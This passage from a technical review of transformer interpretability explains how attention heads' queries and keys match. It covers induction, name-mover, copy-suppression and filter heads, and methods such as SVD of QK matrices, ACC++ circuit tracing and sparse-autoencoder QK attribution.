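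Because of this correlation, the results of a removal experiment can be misleading: removing the strongest induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than 1 billion parameters lost about as little accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two removals had similar effects.

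The results differed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Induction heads can therefore help a model use a long text without being the main way it learns a task from examples.

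The two kinds also seem to be related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no induction head developed from a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads may also still perform induction among other things, which would lower their induction scores. Neither explanation covers what the query and key of a mature function-vector head match on.

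### Steering attention away from a repeated name

Heads can also combine through the query. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gives the name that appears only once, here "Mary", a higher score than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of these sentences. The average logit difference, which is the gap between the two scores before they are converted into probabilities, is 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

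Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of this work. Its main steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads find the first "John" or the token after it. They write information that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) read this information from the second "John" and add it to the stream.
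3. At the same final token, name-mover heads in later layers use the enriched stream to form their queries. The queries match "Mary" better than "John", so the heads read from "Mary" and raise its probability.

To test the connection between the last two steps, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes one head's output only where it enters another part of the model. They ran the model on a sentence in which three unrelated names each appeared once and saved the S-inhibition heads' outputs. They then inserted these outputs into the original run only where the S-inhibition heads fed into the name movers' queries. The name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". This is strong evidence that the S-inhibition heads affect where the name movers attend by changing the name movers' queries.

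The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its earlier position. Both signals affect the name movers, position more strongly. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads that detect the repeat with outputs encoding a different position. The logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

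Researchers who applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-2 small in 2024 found that the important features for "position" here encode whether the repeated name originally came before or after "and". To test this, they built sentences with different names and added filler text, which changed the absolute positions and the distance between the two mentions, and kept only the order of the names relative to "and". When they patched in the outputs of two attention layers from these sentences, the model kept about 93 per cent of its logit difference, where 0 per cent is the result of setting those outputs to zero. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43 per cent.

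This finding also changes the account of how the query works, because the S-inhibition heads sometimes guide attention towards the correct name as well as away from the wrong one. In "John and Mary … John", the query encodes a repeated name that came before "and", which raises the score of Mary, the name after "and". In "Mary and John … John", the query encodes a repeated name that came after "and", which lowers the score of John, the name in that position. For one path into a name mover, eight pairs of query and key features explained 62 per cent of the variation in the score across 100 prompts.

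If the model relies on repetition, repeating the correct name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary the drink. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found parts of the circuit in the model's weights. They split each weight matrix into simple components that are active on different inputs. In one induction head, a query component is active on names and a key component is active on tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. Removing a pair from one S-inhibition head also greatly weakened its usual attention pattern. The induction head's pair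 is broader than the mechanism requires, because it matches any name with a token after any name. Without help from other components, it can't distinguish a token after "John" from one after "Mary".

### Matching on the predicted word

A query can also encode a word that the model predicts will come next. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found this in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of two heads that lower the probability of the correct name in the previous task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it is already in the text. The head's query at "and" contains this prediction and matches the key at "love". The head then attends to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely.

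McDougall and colleagues first looked for this match in the head's weights. They built a query from the direction the model uses to predict a token, and compared it with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. But GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so the head might match any two similar vectors. To check this, they built the query from the vector for a word the model has just read. The token's own key was then the best match much less consistently, which suggests that the head responds specifically to predictions.

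They also tested how much of the head's behaviour this explains on ordinary web text. At each position, they let the head respond only to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and replaced its response to other tokens with an average. They also kept only the part of the output that lowered each token's own probability. With both restrictions, the head reproduced 76.9 per cent of its original direct effect on the model's predictions. With only the first, it reproduced 95.2 per cent.

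The weights test used simplified queries. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head's actual queries to the directions for predicted tokens, they recovered less of its effect, so the actual queries contain other useful information. The predicted word still explains much of where the head attends.

### Matching on a requested category

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied questions that ask a model to pick an item of a given category, such as a fruit, from a list. In Llama-70B, they found heads in the middle layers whose queries encode the requested category. The keys encode each item's category, so a head whose query encodes "fruit" attends to the fruit in the list.

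Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by moving queries between prompts. For example, the task in one prompt is to find the fruit in a list, and the task in another is to find the vehicle in a different list that also contains a fruit. In a normal run of the second prompt, a filter head attends to the vehicle. When they replaced the head's query at the last token with its query from the first prompt, it attended to the fruit in the second list. The two lists had no items in common, so the query must have encoded the category and not just the first answer.

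Changing one head's query often didn't change the model's answer, partly because other heads counteracted the change. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a small set of heads that could change it together. When they replaced these heads' queries with those from another prompt, the model selected an item of that prompt's category in 86 per cent of cases. They had chosen the heads using categories of objects, but the same replacement also worked for people's professions in 84 per cent of cases, for the countries of landmarks in 58 per cent and for nationalities in 50 per cent. It worked for rhymes in only 4 per cent, which suggests that the heads match on meaning and can't apply every rule a prompt might specify.

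The transferred queries also worked across languages and list formats. In lists with seven other items, they still succeeded in nearly 80 per cent of cases. Sen Sharma and colleagues saved the queries before the rotary encoding step, so the category did not depend on the position of the original question. They group filter heads with heads that match mainly on content.

However, transferring the queries usually failed when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute this to a different strategy, in which the model checks each item as it reads it and stores the result in that item's vector. The final query then only has to find an item whose stored result is a match, and a new category in the query can't change results that are already stored.

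### Finding things that belong together

A model needs more than a category to track which things belong together. If the text is "Ann loves pie, Tom loves soup, Eve loves rice" and the question is "Who loves soup?", all three possible answers are people. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes two main ways to find Tom. The order mechanism looks up the person in the second group, because soup is in the second group. The lexical mechanism looks up the person linked to the word "soup".

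In a normal prompt, both mechanisms give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used patching to separate them. Suppose another prompt has different people and soup is in the third group. Patching its final state into the first prompt would lead the order mechanism to Eve, who is in the first prompt's third group, and the lexical mechanism to Tom. Across nine models, the researchers found that the order mechanism works well near the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle of longer ones. There, the models rely more on the lexical mechanism and on a third mechanism that points directly to the answer.

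These patches identify the information that guides retrieval, but they change the whole residual stream at the final position rather than a particular head's query. Lee and colleagues looked for order and lexical information in the queries and keys themselves.

### Matching one number with another

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare two numbers to help predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the length of earlier lines, and it represents both numbers as points along curves in the residual stream.

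If line widths are represented on a circle, a query's score can peak at any width. On a straight line through the origin, a query that favoured larger widths would always give the largest width the highest score. Suppose a width of w characters corresponds to an angle of 2w degrees, so that a line of 60 characters has a key at 120 degrees. Suppose also that the query for a current count of c characters has an angle of 2c + 10 degrees. The match between query and key is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 after 10 characters, 0.87 after 40 and 1 after 55. The extra 10 degrees make the match peak 5 characters before the end of the line, when the model must compute whether the next word will fit.

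The real curves occupy more dimensions than a circle, but the QK matrices of some heads align them in a similar way. These heads attend to an earlier line break as the current line approaches its full width. Their offsets differ, and together they give a more precise estimate of the space left. Gurnee and colleagues changed the character count in the residual stream and found that the predicted line breaks changed too. They also found character sequences, such as "@@", that could draw the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupt the prediction.

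### Which mechanisms have researchers found in larger models?

The most detailed accounts come from small models, but some of the mechanisms also have support from interventions in large ones.

| Mechanism | Models with supporting interventions | Evidence from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Small models, and models of up to 7 billion parameters for the advantage of later tokens | Heads with the same behaviour in a model with 13 billion parameters |
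| Avoiding a repeated name | GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | A few heads directly affect the answer in GPT-2 medium, but not all of them attend to the names |
| Copy suppression | GPT-2 small | A similar match in the weights of GPT-2 medium, and weaker signs in Pythia |
| Filtering by category | Llama-70B | Additional results from Gemma-27B |
| Order and lexical retrieval | Nine models from several families | – |
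| Counting characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | – |

Finding the same kind of head in a larger model doesn't show that the whole circuit is the same. Wang and colleagues traced the query for "Mary" back through several groups of heads, but their early look at GPT-2 medium suggested more complex behaviour there. The filter-head experiments show that a query in Llama-70B encodes a category, but moving a finished query between prompts doesn't show how earlier layers put the category in the query.

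## Can a head's query-key matrix be split into readable parts?

The researchers in the previous section designed separate experiments for each kind of head. A more general approach starts from the QK matrix, which determines how a head's scores depend on the residual stream. In GPT-2 small this matrix has 768 × 768 entries, too many to read one by one. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as a sum of at most 64 simple parts, called modes, and researchers hope that each mode corresponds to a property the head matches on.

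### How the split works

Each mode has a direction u on the query side, a direction v on the key side and a strength s, also known as a singular value. Every direction has length 1. The u's of different modes are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The QK matrix is the sum of its modes:

W_QK = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

If we put this sum into the score formula and leave out the division by √d_head, we get:

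score = (x_q · u_1) s_1 (v_1 · x_k) + (x_q · u_2) s_2 (v_2 · x_k) + …

Each term multiplies the mode's strength by the amount of u in the stream at the query's position and by the amount of v in the stream at the key's position. If either amount is zero, the mode contributes nothing.

For example, let the two streams be x_q = (1, 0.5) and x_k = (0.2, 1). The table shows how their score splits under two QK matrices.

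| Rows of the matrix | Query direction | Key direction | Strength | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | |
| | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 3.1 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | |
| | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.1 |

Both matrices have strengths of 3 and 1, but they pair directions differently. Each mode of the first matrix pairs two different directions, so the head matches one property at the query with another at the key. When each mode pairs a direction with itself, as in the second matrix, the head matches a property at the query with the same property at the key. Researchers have used this difference to study whether heads in vision models match similar patches.

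Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves a mode unchanged. Amounts of −2 and −3 therefore contribute as much as amounts of 2 and 3, so a single mode can cover two unrelated kinds of match.

The modes add up exactly to the original matrix, but that isn't evidence that they mean anything, because every matrix can be split this way, even one filled with random numbers. Other exact splits also exist. With query directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the first matrix still gives a score of 3.1, but it divides into 2.4 and 0.7 instead of 3 and 0.1. The matching key directions point along (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which are not at right angles. SVD is special because its query directions are at right angles to each other and so are its key directions, but it isn't obvious why the features in a trained network should be.

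### When should a mode match a feature?

Franco and Crovella (2024) found an early sign that the modes might be meaningful in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They ran GPT-2 small on the two-name sentences from the previous section and split its heads' scores into modes. They treated the largest group of contributions that added up to zero or less as noise. Typically 20 or fewer modes remained, often only two or three, and which ones depended on the input.

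This way of counting can make a score look simpler than it is. If five modes contribute 5, 3, 1, −2 and −4, the score is 3. The rule keeps only the first mode, although some of the others are nearly as large in magnitude.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated why modes might match features, using a toy model whose features they could observe directly. The model represents 20 features as directions in a 10-dimensional space, and each token is a sum of features. They trained the model to reconstruct which features each token contains. They also trained its single attention head to attend from a query token to a key token when the query token contains one chosen feature and the key token contains another.

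After training, the head's matrix had only one strong mode, whose query direction matched the first chosen feature and whose key direction matched the second. Both features had also become orthogonal to all the others. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, each pair had its own mode, and pairs with higher target scores had stronger modes.

Both training objectives contribute to this result. The head must score the chosen pair high and other pairs low, which turns the mode towards the chosen features. Reconstruction is easier when features overlap less, which pushes them apart.

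Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also proved that, for one chosen pair of features x_1 and y_1, the best QK matrix has a single mode with these directions:

u ∝ Σ_X^(−1) x_1 and v ∝ Σ_Y^(−1) y_1

Here Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how all the query-side and key-side features, respectively, are spread across the space. If the features are spread evenly, the mode matches the chosen pair exactly. Otherwise, it tilts away from directions that many other features share.

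A second theorem guarantees an approximate match when the features are spread slightly unevenly. If the unevenness is the same on both sides, it must be below about 0.21 on the paper's scale. In GPT-2 small, with sparse autoencoder features standing in for the true ones, the measured values were between 10 and 55, so the theorem doesn't apply. The match in the toy model was better than the theorem guarantees. With unevenness close to GPT-2's maximum, the average cosine between features and their modes stayed above 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees). But the toy model was an easier case than a real model, because the chosen features started at right angles and the researchers stretched the space in only one direction.

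Several features can each match a mode only if they are nearly at right angles. A third theorem shows that a penalty on overlap can push a second pair's features away from the first pair's, but it assumes a target matrix whose directions are already at right angles, and real features may overlap. Suppose a head matches "month" with "month" and "holiday" with "holiday", each with strength 1, and the two features have a cosine of 0.6. One mode points along their sum, with strength 1.6, and the other along their difference, with strength 0.4. The first mode responds to both months and holidays, and neither mode matches a single feature.

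A head can also have too few modes to give each feature pair its own. When the toy head had more feature pairs to match than dimensions, the least important pairs shared the weakest mode, so the head could confuse them. Most other modes still matched a single pair.

In real models, researchers don't know the true features, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested a prediction. If modes match features, a few modes should account for most of a head's preference for one token. They measured this preference as the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, they examined 12 heads on one prompt containing two names. By the end of training, one to four modes were typically enough. In GPT-2 small, a few modes were also enough in most cases across 128 prompts.

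They also replaced the modes in Pythia with randomly rotated ones of the same strengths, and the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few modes. This test used a measure that includes the size of negative contributions, so it avoids the counting problem above. The result is good evidence that training makes some heads rely on particular modes, but it doesn't establish that each of those modes is a readable feature. In many cases, the largest contributions came from some of the weakest modes.

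### Tracing the sources of a match

After finding the modes that made a head attend to a token, we can ask which earlier parts of the model wrote the matching directions into the stream. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, introduced a method for this, called ACC. Its successor, ACC++, comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. It works as follows:

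1. Choose a head and two positions with a high attention weight between them.
2. Divide the stream at the query's position into the outputs of the token embedding and of every earlier head and MLP.
3. Split each output along the query directions of the head's modes. Each combination of a component and a mode is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight.
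5. Remove the candidates in order, starting with the highest estimate, and recalculate the weight each time. Stop when the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that made the head attend.

The method then does the same on the key side. It builds a whole circuit by starting with the components that directly affect the answer and working backwards through the signals it finds.

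In the example above, suppose the query's stream of (1, 0.5) is the sum of (0.2, 0.5) from the embedding and (0.8, 0) from an earlier head. With the first matrix, the earlier head contributes 2.4 through the first mode. The embedding contributes 0.6 through the first mode and 0.1 through the second. The three contributions add up to 3.1. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 9,200 possible contributions of this kind on the query side and about as many on the key side.

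Step 4 has to account for the softmax, because raising one score matters only if the competing scores rise less. ACC++ uses integrated gradients, which multiplies all the scores by a number t and follows the attention weight as t rises from 0 to 1. If a candidate adds c_j to the score at position j, its importance for the weight at position s is:

importance = average over t of p_s(t) × (c_s − sum over j of p_j(t) c_j) / √d_head

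where p_j(t) is the weight at position j for a given t. A candidate that adds 2 to every score has an importance of zero, since it doesn't change any weight. All the importances together add up to the difference between the actual weight and an even share.

ACC used a simpler stand-in for the softmax and chose components and modes separately, so its circuits included many unnecessary parts. The table compares circuit sizes. An edge is a signal that one component sends to a head.

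| Task | Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (two names) | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |
| | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 |
| Comparing numbers | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 |

The smaller circuits overlap with circuits from patching experiments about as well as the larger ones did. However, a lower threshold gives a larger circuit. For the task with two names, Franco, Rohr and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times an even share, or 0.17 for 15 positions. They also fix the order of removal in advance, so the result isn't necessarily the smallest set that would work.

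ACC++ needs only one run of the model, because it calculates the effect of each removal on one head's attention weight. This calculation doesn't test whether the signal affects the answer. In separate interventions on the task with two names, removing signals changed performance more than removing random ones, with very little change to the residual stream as a whole.

The method also doesn't show what causes an MLP to write a signal. For example, when Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method traces a layer 18 head's attention to "Dallas" back to a signal that the layer 17 MLP adds at "is", but no further.

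Biases and rotary encoding make the decomposition harder because the score then depends on more than the QK matrix. ACC used an extra coordinate for biases and, for rotary encoding, a separate matrix for each distance between tokens. ACC++ adjusts the streams instead, so each head needs only one decomposition. It adds a constant vector that the query or key matrix turns into the bias, and it transforms each stream so that the same matrix produces the rotated query or key. The scores remain exact as long as the query and key matrices preserve all the head's dimensions, which they did in the models tested.

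The transformation depends on position, so a mode can correspond to different directions in the original stream at different positions. This makes it harder to treat a mode as one fixed feature. In a toy model with rotary encoding, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella found that modes of the unrotated matrix could still match features, and that the model represented position-independent features in the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions.

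### How many signals can be read?

Franco, Rohr and colleagues used language models to describe the signals from 100 prompts with two names, over 13,000 in each model studied. For each signal, they calculated the direction on the other side that matches it best, then searched 10,000 text samples for pairs of tokens that fit both directions. One language model proposed a description from the 40 strongest examples. A second judged whether the description fitted 20 of those examples and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model judged that the description fitted the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones.

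| Model | Interpretable signals | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 63% | 70% |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 65% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, and an earlier study of sparse autoencoder features reported 76 per cent. Even a vague description can do better than chance, so the test is fairly easy to pass. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, also warn that automatic methods can find plausible descriptions for random features. The ACC++ test compares strong examples with random examples but doesn't compare signals with random directions, so we can't tell how much of the 63 per cent accuracy is due to the modes being special.

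The descriptions are more convincing when they help explain a difference in behaviour. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced circuits on 3,000 prompts, which covered 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither pattern was clear.

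In GPT-2 small, the same name-mover head works in both groups but receives very different query signals. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is automatically described as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes the matching signal at "to", and the name mover then attends to "Kelly". On other text, this signal appears at, for example, the hyphen just before the "2" in "IRS-1 and IRS-2". If the correct name comes first, the circuit uses more general signals about repeated structures. This agrees with the previous section's finding, reached by a different method, that the position signal encodes whether a name came before or after "and".

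Signals can also differ between languages even when the components are the same. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation between circuit distance and linguistic distance of 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for language family. The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. Four languages make only six pairs, so these correlations are tentative.

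### Heads as gated channels

The QK modes affect how much a head reads from each position, but the head must also write something useful. Cho and colleagues therefore apply SVD to the OV circuit as well, and describe each head as a channel with gates. The QK modes work like locks and keys: the receiving token must contain a mode's query direction and the source token the same mode's key direction. The source must also contain at least one of the directions that the OV circuit reads. If a_j is one of these directions and w_j its strength, the vector that the source offers, before the attention weight scales it, has length:

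length = √(w_1² (a_1 · x_k)² + w_2² (a_2 · x_k)² + …)

A query direction without a matching key therefore has no effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits weights differently, describes a query component that is active on linking verbs such as "be". On some of these verbs, the component is strongly active but has no causal importance, because it can affect attention only if a matching key component is also active.

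Cho and colleagues generated descriptions for the three strongest query, key and OV input directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head in layer 11, the second QK mode pairs festivals on the query side with months, holidays and seasonal events on the key side. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween" and copies information about it. Setting the strength of this mode to zero disrupted the attention from "pumpkin". This experiment is much stronger evidence than the description alone, because it changes only this mode of the head.

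Other modes in the same head concern places. A name such as "Halloween head" would leave these out, whereas SVD can give a polysemantic head several descriptions. But Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may mix several features, or that one feature may need several directions. The automatic method gave many of the directions they tested a score of zero.

They also measured how much each of 800 words changes a model's answers across a range of questions. Words with a larger effect, such as the names of famous people, tended to have larger components along the strongest key and OV directions. This suggests heads are generally better at reading from words with specific meanings than from vague ones such as pronouns.

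### Strong modes that have no effect

Selecting the three strongest modes can miss modes that have more effect on the attention weights. Suppose a mode has strength 3 and the query's component along it is 1. If every key also has a component of 1, the mode adds 3 to every score and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A mode of strength 1 with the same query component has more effect if the keys' components along it are 0 and 2, because it raises one score by 2 and leaves the other unchanged.

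Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, looked for strong modes that real inputs leave unused. They ranked each mode by this measure:

importance = s × √(variance of x · u across tokens × variance of x · v across tokens)

They then removed the lowest-ranked modes without retraining. When they did this in the middle layers of RoBERTa, a text model, it had an F1 score of 59.8 on questions about news articles. When they ranked modes by strength alone, the score was only 20.7, even though they kept about ten more modes per head. In the last four layers, keeping an average of 29 of 64 modes lowered the F1 score on another set of questions only from 83.0 to 82.9. Some layers need far more of their modes, however. Discarding the same share of total importance from the middle layers lowered the score to 52.2.

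The measure can still be wrong about individual modes. It is zero if every query has the same component along u, even if the keys differ, but such a mode can favour some keys over others for every query, as happens with attention sinks.

With rotary encoding, removing an unused mode may change how the head responds to position. Even if all tokens have the same components along the mode, its contribution can vary with the distance between them. Sanyal and colleagues still found their ranking useful in Llama-2-7B, which has rotary encoding. Removing modes from the layers selected by the ranking raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while removing them from another group of layers raised it to 8.11.

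### Modes with nearly equal strengths

The directions of a mode are well defined only if its strength differs enough from those of the other modes. For example, the matrix with rows (2.01, 0) and (0, 1.99) and the matrix with rows (2, 0.01) and (0.01, 2) differ by at most 0.01 in each entry, and both have strengths of 2.01 and 1.99. But the first has directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, a difference of 45 degrees. If two strengths are exactly equal, infinitely many choices of directions are equally valid.

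Franco, Loughridge and Crovella's proof of approximate alignment depends on this separation. It uses a theorem that limits the error in a direction to the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between strengths. The proof covers only one feature pair, for which the gap is large. In their experiments with several pairs, they gave each pair a different target score, so the results don't show whether modes match features that are equally important to a head.

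Within one trained model, the matrix is fixed, so Franco, Rohr and colleagues can compare the same modes across prompts. Giving each direction its own meaning is difficult, because two heads could behave almost identically but have different directions, and a single feature could be spread over several modes of similar strength. The space those modes span together is more stable, so interpreting them as a group is safer.

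Lee and colleagues use data to look for such spaces instead of taking directions from the QK matrix. Their method isolates the part of the queries and keys that carries a chosen feature and estimates how many dimensions the feature occupies. It can also measure how much of a score the chosen features leave unexplained. Unlike this method, SVD doesn't require researchers to know in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't either, and they don't require features to be at right angles, but they have to be trained first.

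## Which learned features make a head attend to a token?

QK attribution divides an attention score into contributions from pairs of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. These features are already labelled, whereas researchers who use SVD to split a QK matrix into modes must then work out what each direction means.

### Dividing a score among pairs of features

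The method starts by writing both residual streams as sums of SAE features:

x_q = b + e_q + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …

x_k = b + e_k + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + …

The d's are the SAE's directions, and a_i and c_i are the strengths of feature i at the two positions. The constant vector b is the SAE's bias. The errors e_q and e_k are the parts of each stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If we put these sums into the score formula and multiply out, we get one term for each combination of a query-side part and a key-side part:

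feature i with feature j: a_i c_j (d_i^T W_QK d_j) / √d_head

feature i with the bias: a_i (d_i^T W_QK b) / √d_head

the bias with feature j: c_j (b^T W_QK d_j) / √d_head

the bias with itself: b^T W_QK b / √d_head

The errors add terms of the same form, and all the terms sum exactly to the score. With 60 active features at each position, there are 62 × 62 = 3,844 terms, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

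*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the two factors that set the size of a feature pair's term. The part in brackets depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every text. The strengths a_i and c_j depend on the text, and the term is zero unless both features are present.

Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary". A head at the second "Mary" attends to "Sue". Let d_head be 4, so the divisor is 2, and let two features be active at each position. The table shows their strengths and the terms they produce.

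| | Key: "follows 'Mary'", strength 1.5 | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle", strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary", strength 2 | 2 × 1.5 × 2 / 2 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 / 2 = 0 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle", strength 1 | 1 × 1.5 × 0 / 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 / 2 = 1 |

The score for "Sue" is 3 + 1 = 4. The two matches add to the score independently because each query feature interacts with only one key feature. If the text also contains "Mary went home" and "Aunt Jane", "went" has only the first key feature and scores 3, while "Jane" has only the second and scores 1. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so "Sue" gets e^1, or about 2.7, times the weight of "went" and e^3, or about 20, times the weight of "Jane".

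*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divided scores in this way in GPT-2 small. The text contained "WebM" twice, which the tokenizer splits into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", an induction head attended to the first "M". The largest terms paired a "Web" feature in the query with a feature in the key that is active when the previous token is "Web". A previous-token head in an earlier layer had written most of the key-side feature. Earlier researchers had inferred this mechanism from whole heads rather than features.

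### Linking attention to the answer

A large model has thousands of heads, and most of them may be irrelevant to a given answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore combine QK attribution with attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt contribute to later features and to the output. Earlier versions of these graphs treated the attention weights as fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated a name, the graph showed that the model had copied it from earlier in the text, but not why the heads had attended to that name rather than another word.

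Connecting the two methods requires knowing which heads carry each link in the graph. This is difficult if the linked features are several layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head at each layer or bypass them all, which gives 13^5, or about 371,000, possible routes over five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and linking only features in adjacent layers, so each route contains at most one head.

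They then calculate each head's loading, which is its contribution to the link between a source feature s and a target feature t:

head loading = a_s a_t × (d_t^T W_OV d_s) × attention weight

W_OV is the matrix of the head's OV circuit. If both strengths are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV term of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09. A head with an attention weight of 0.3 and an OV term of 2 has a loading of 0.6, so it contributes more to this link despite its lower attention weight. The researchers run QK attribution on the heads with the highest loadings.

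Using SAEs at every layer makes the links through MLPs nonlinear, so those links may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried dictionaries that replace or describe the attention layers' outputs, but the errors built up from layer to layer and dominated the graphs.

### Repeating a name

One of their prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". A small set of heads carries "Sally" to the final token. The heads' QK attributions suggest two overlapping heuristics: attending to any name, and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle.

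To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of only the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. It evidently still represented that an aunt's name should come next, but could no longer find the right one.

The researchers suspect they had to steer so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

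The aunt features at "Sally" depend on an earlier step, in which heads at "Sally" attend to the preceding word, "Aunt". The attributions for these heads mostly pair "first name" features in the query with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." in the key. This is a match on content, whereas the previous-token heads described earlier match on distance. But Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of the analysis and expect it to matter when a text contains several titles and names.

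The worked example above simplifies another of their prompts, which the model completes with "Sue". They found the same two independent pairings in that prompt and no strong cross terms. They also found other contributions, including one from the query-side bias interacting with name features in the key. This term doesn't depend on the current token, so it gives the heads a general tendency to attend to names.

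Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, traced the query and key of an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches on rhyme instead of exact tokens. In a poem, the second token of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represents a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head then raises the probability of the token it attends to, here a line break, just as an induction head that matches exact tokens does.

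### Finding an opposite or a correct answer

Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" ("large"). In the attribution graph for this prompt, a limited number of heads carry the links from features for "small" to features for "large". These heads' attention depends partly on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key.

When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, the model predicted "grand" much less strongly and began to predict "petit" and words with similar meanings, such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect. The "opposite" features therefore help determine whether the heads that turn "small" into "large" are active on this prompt.

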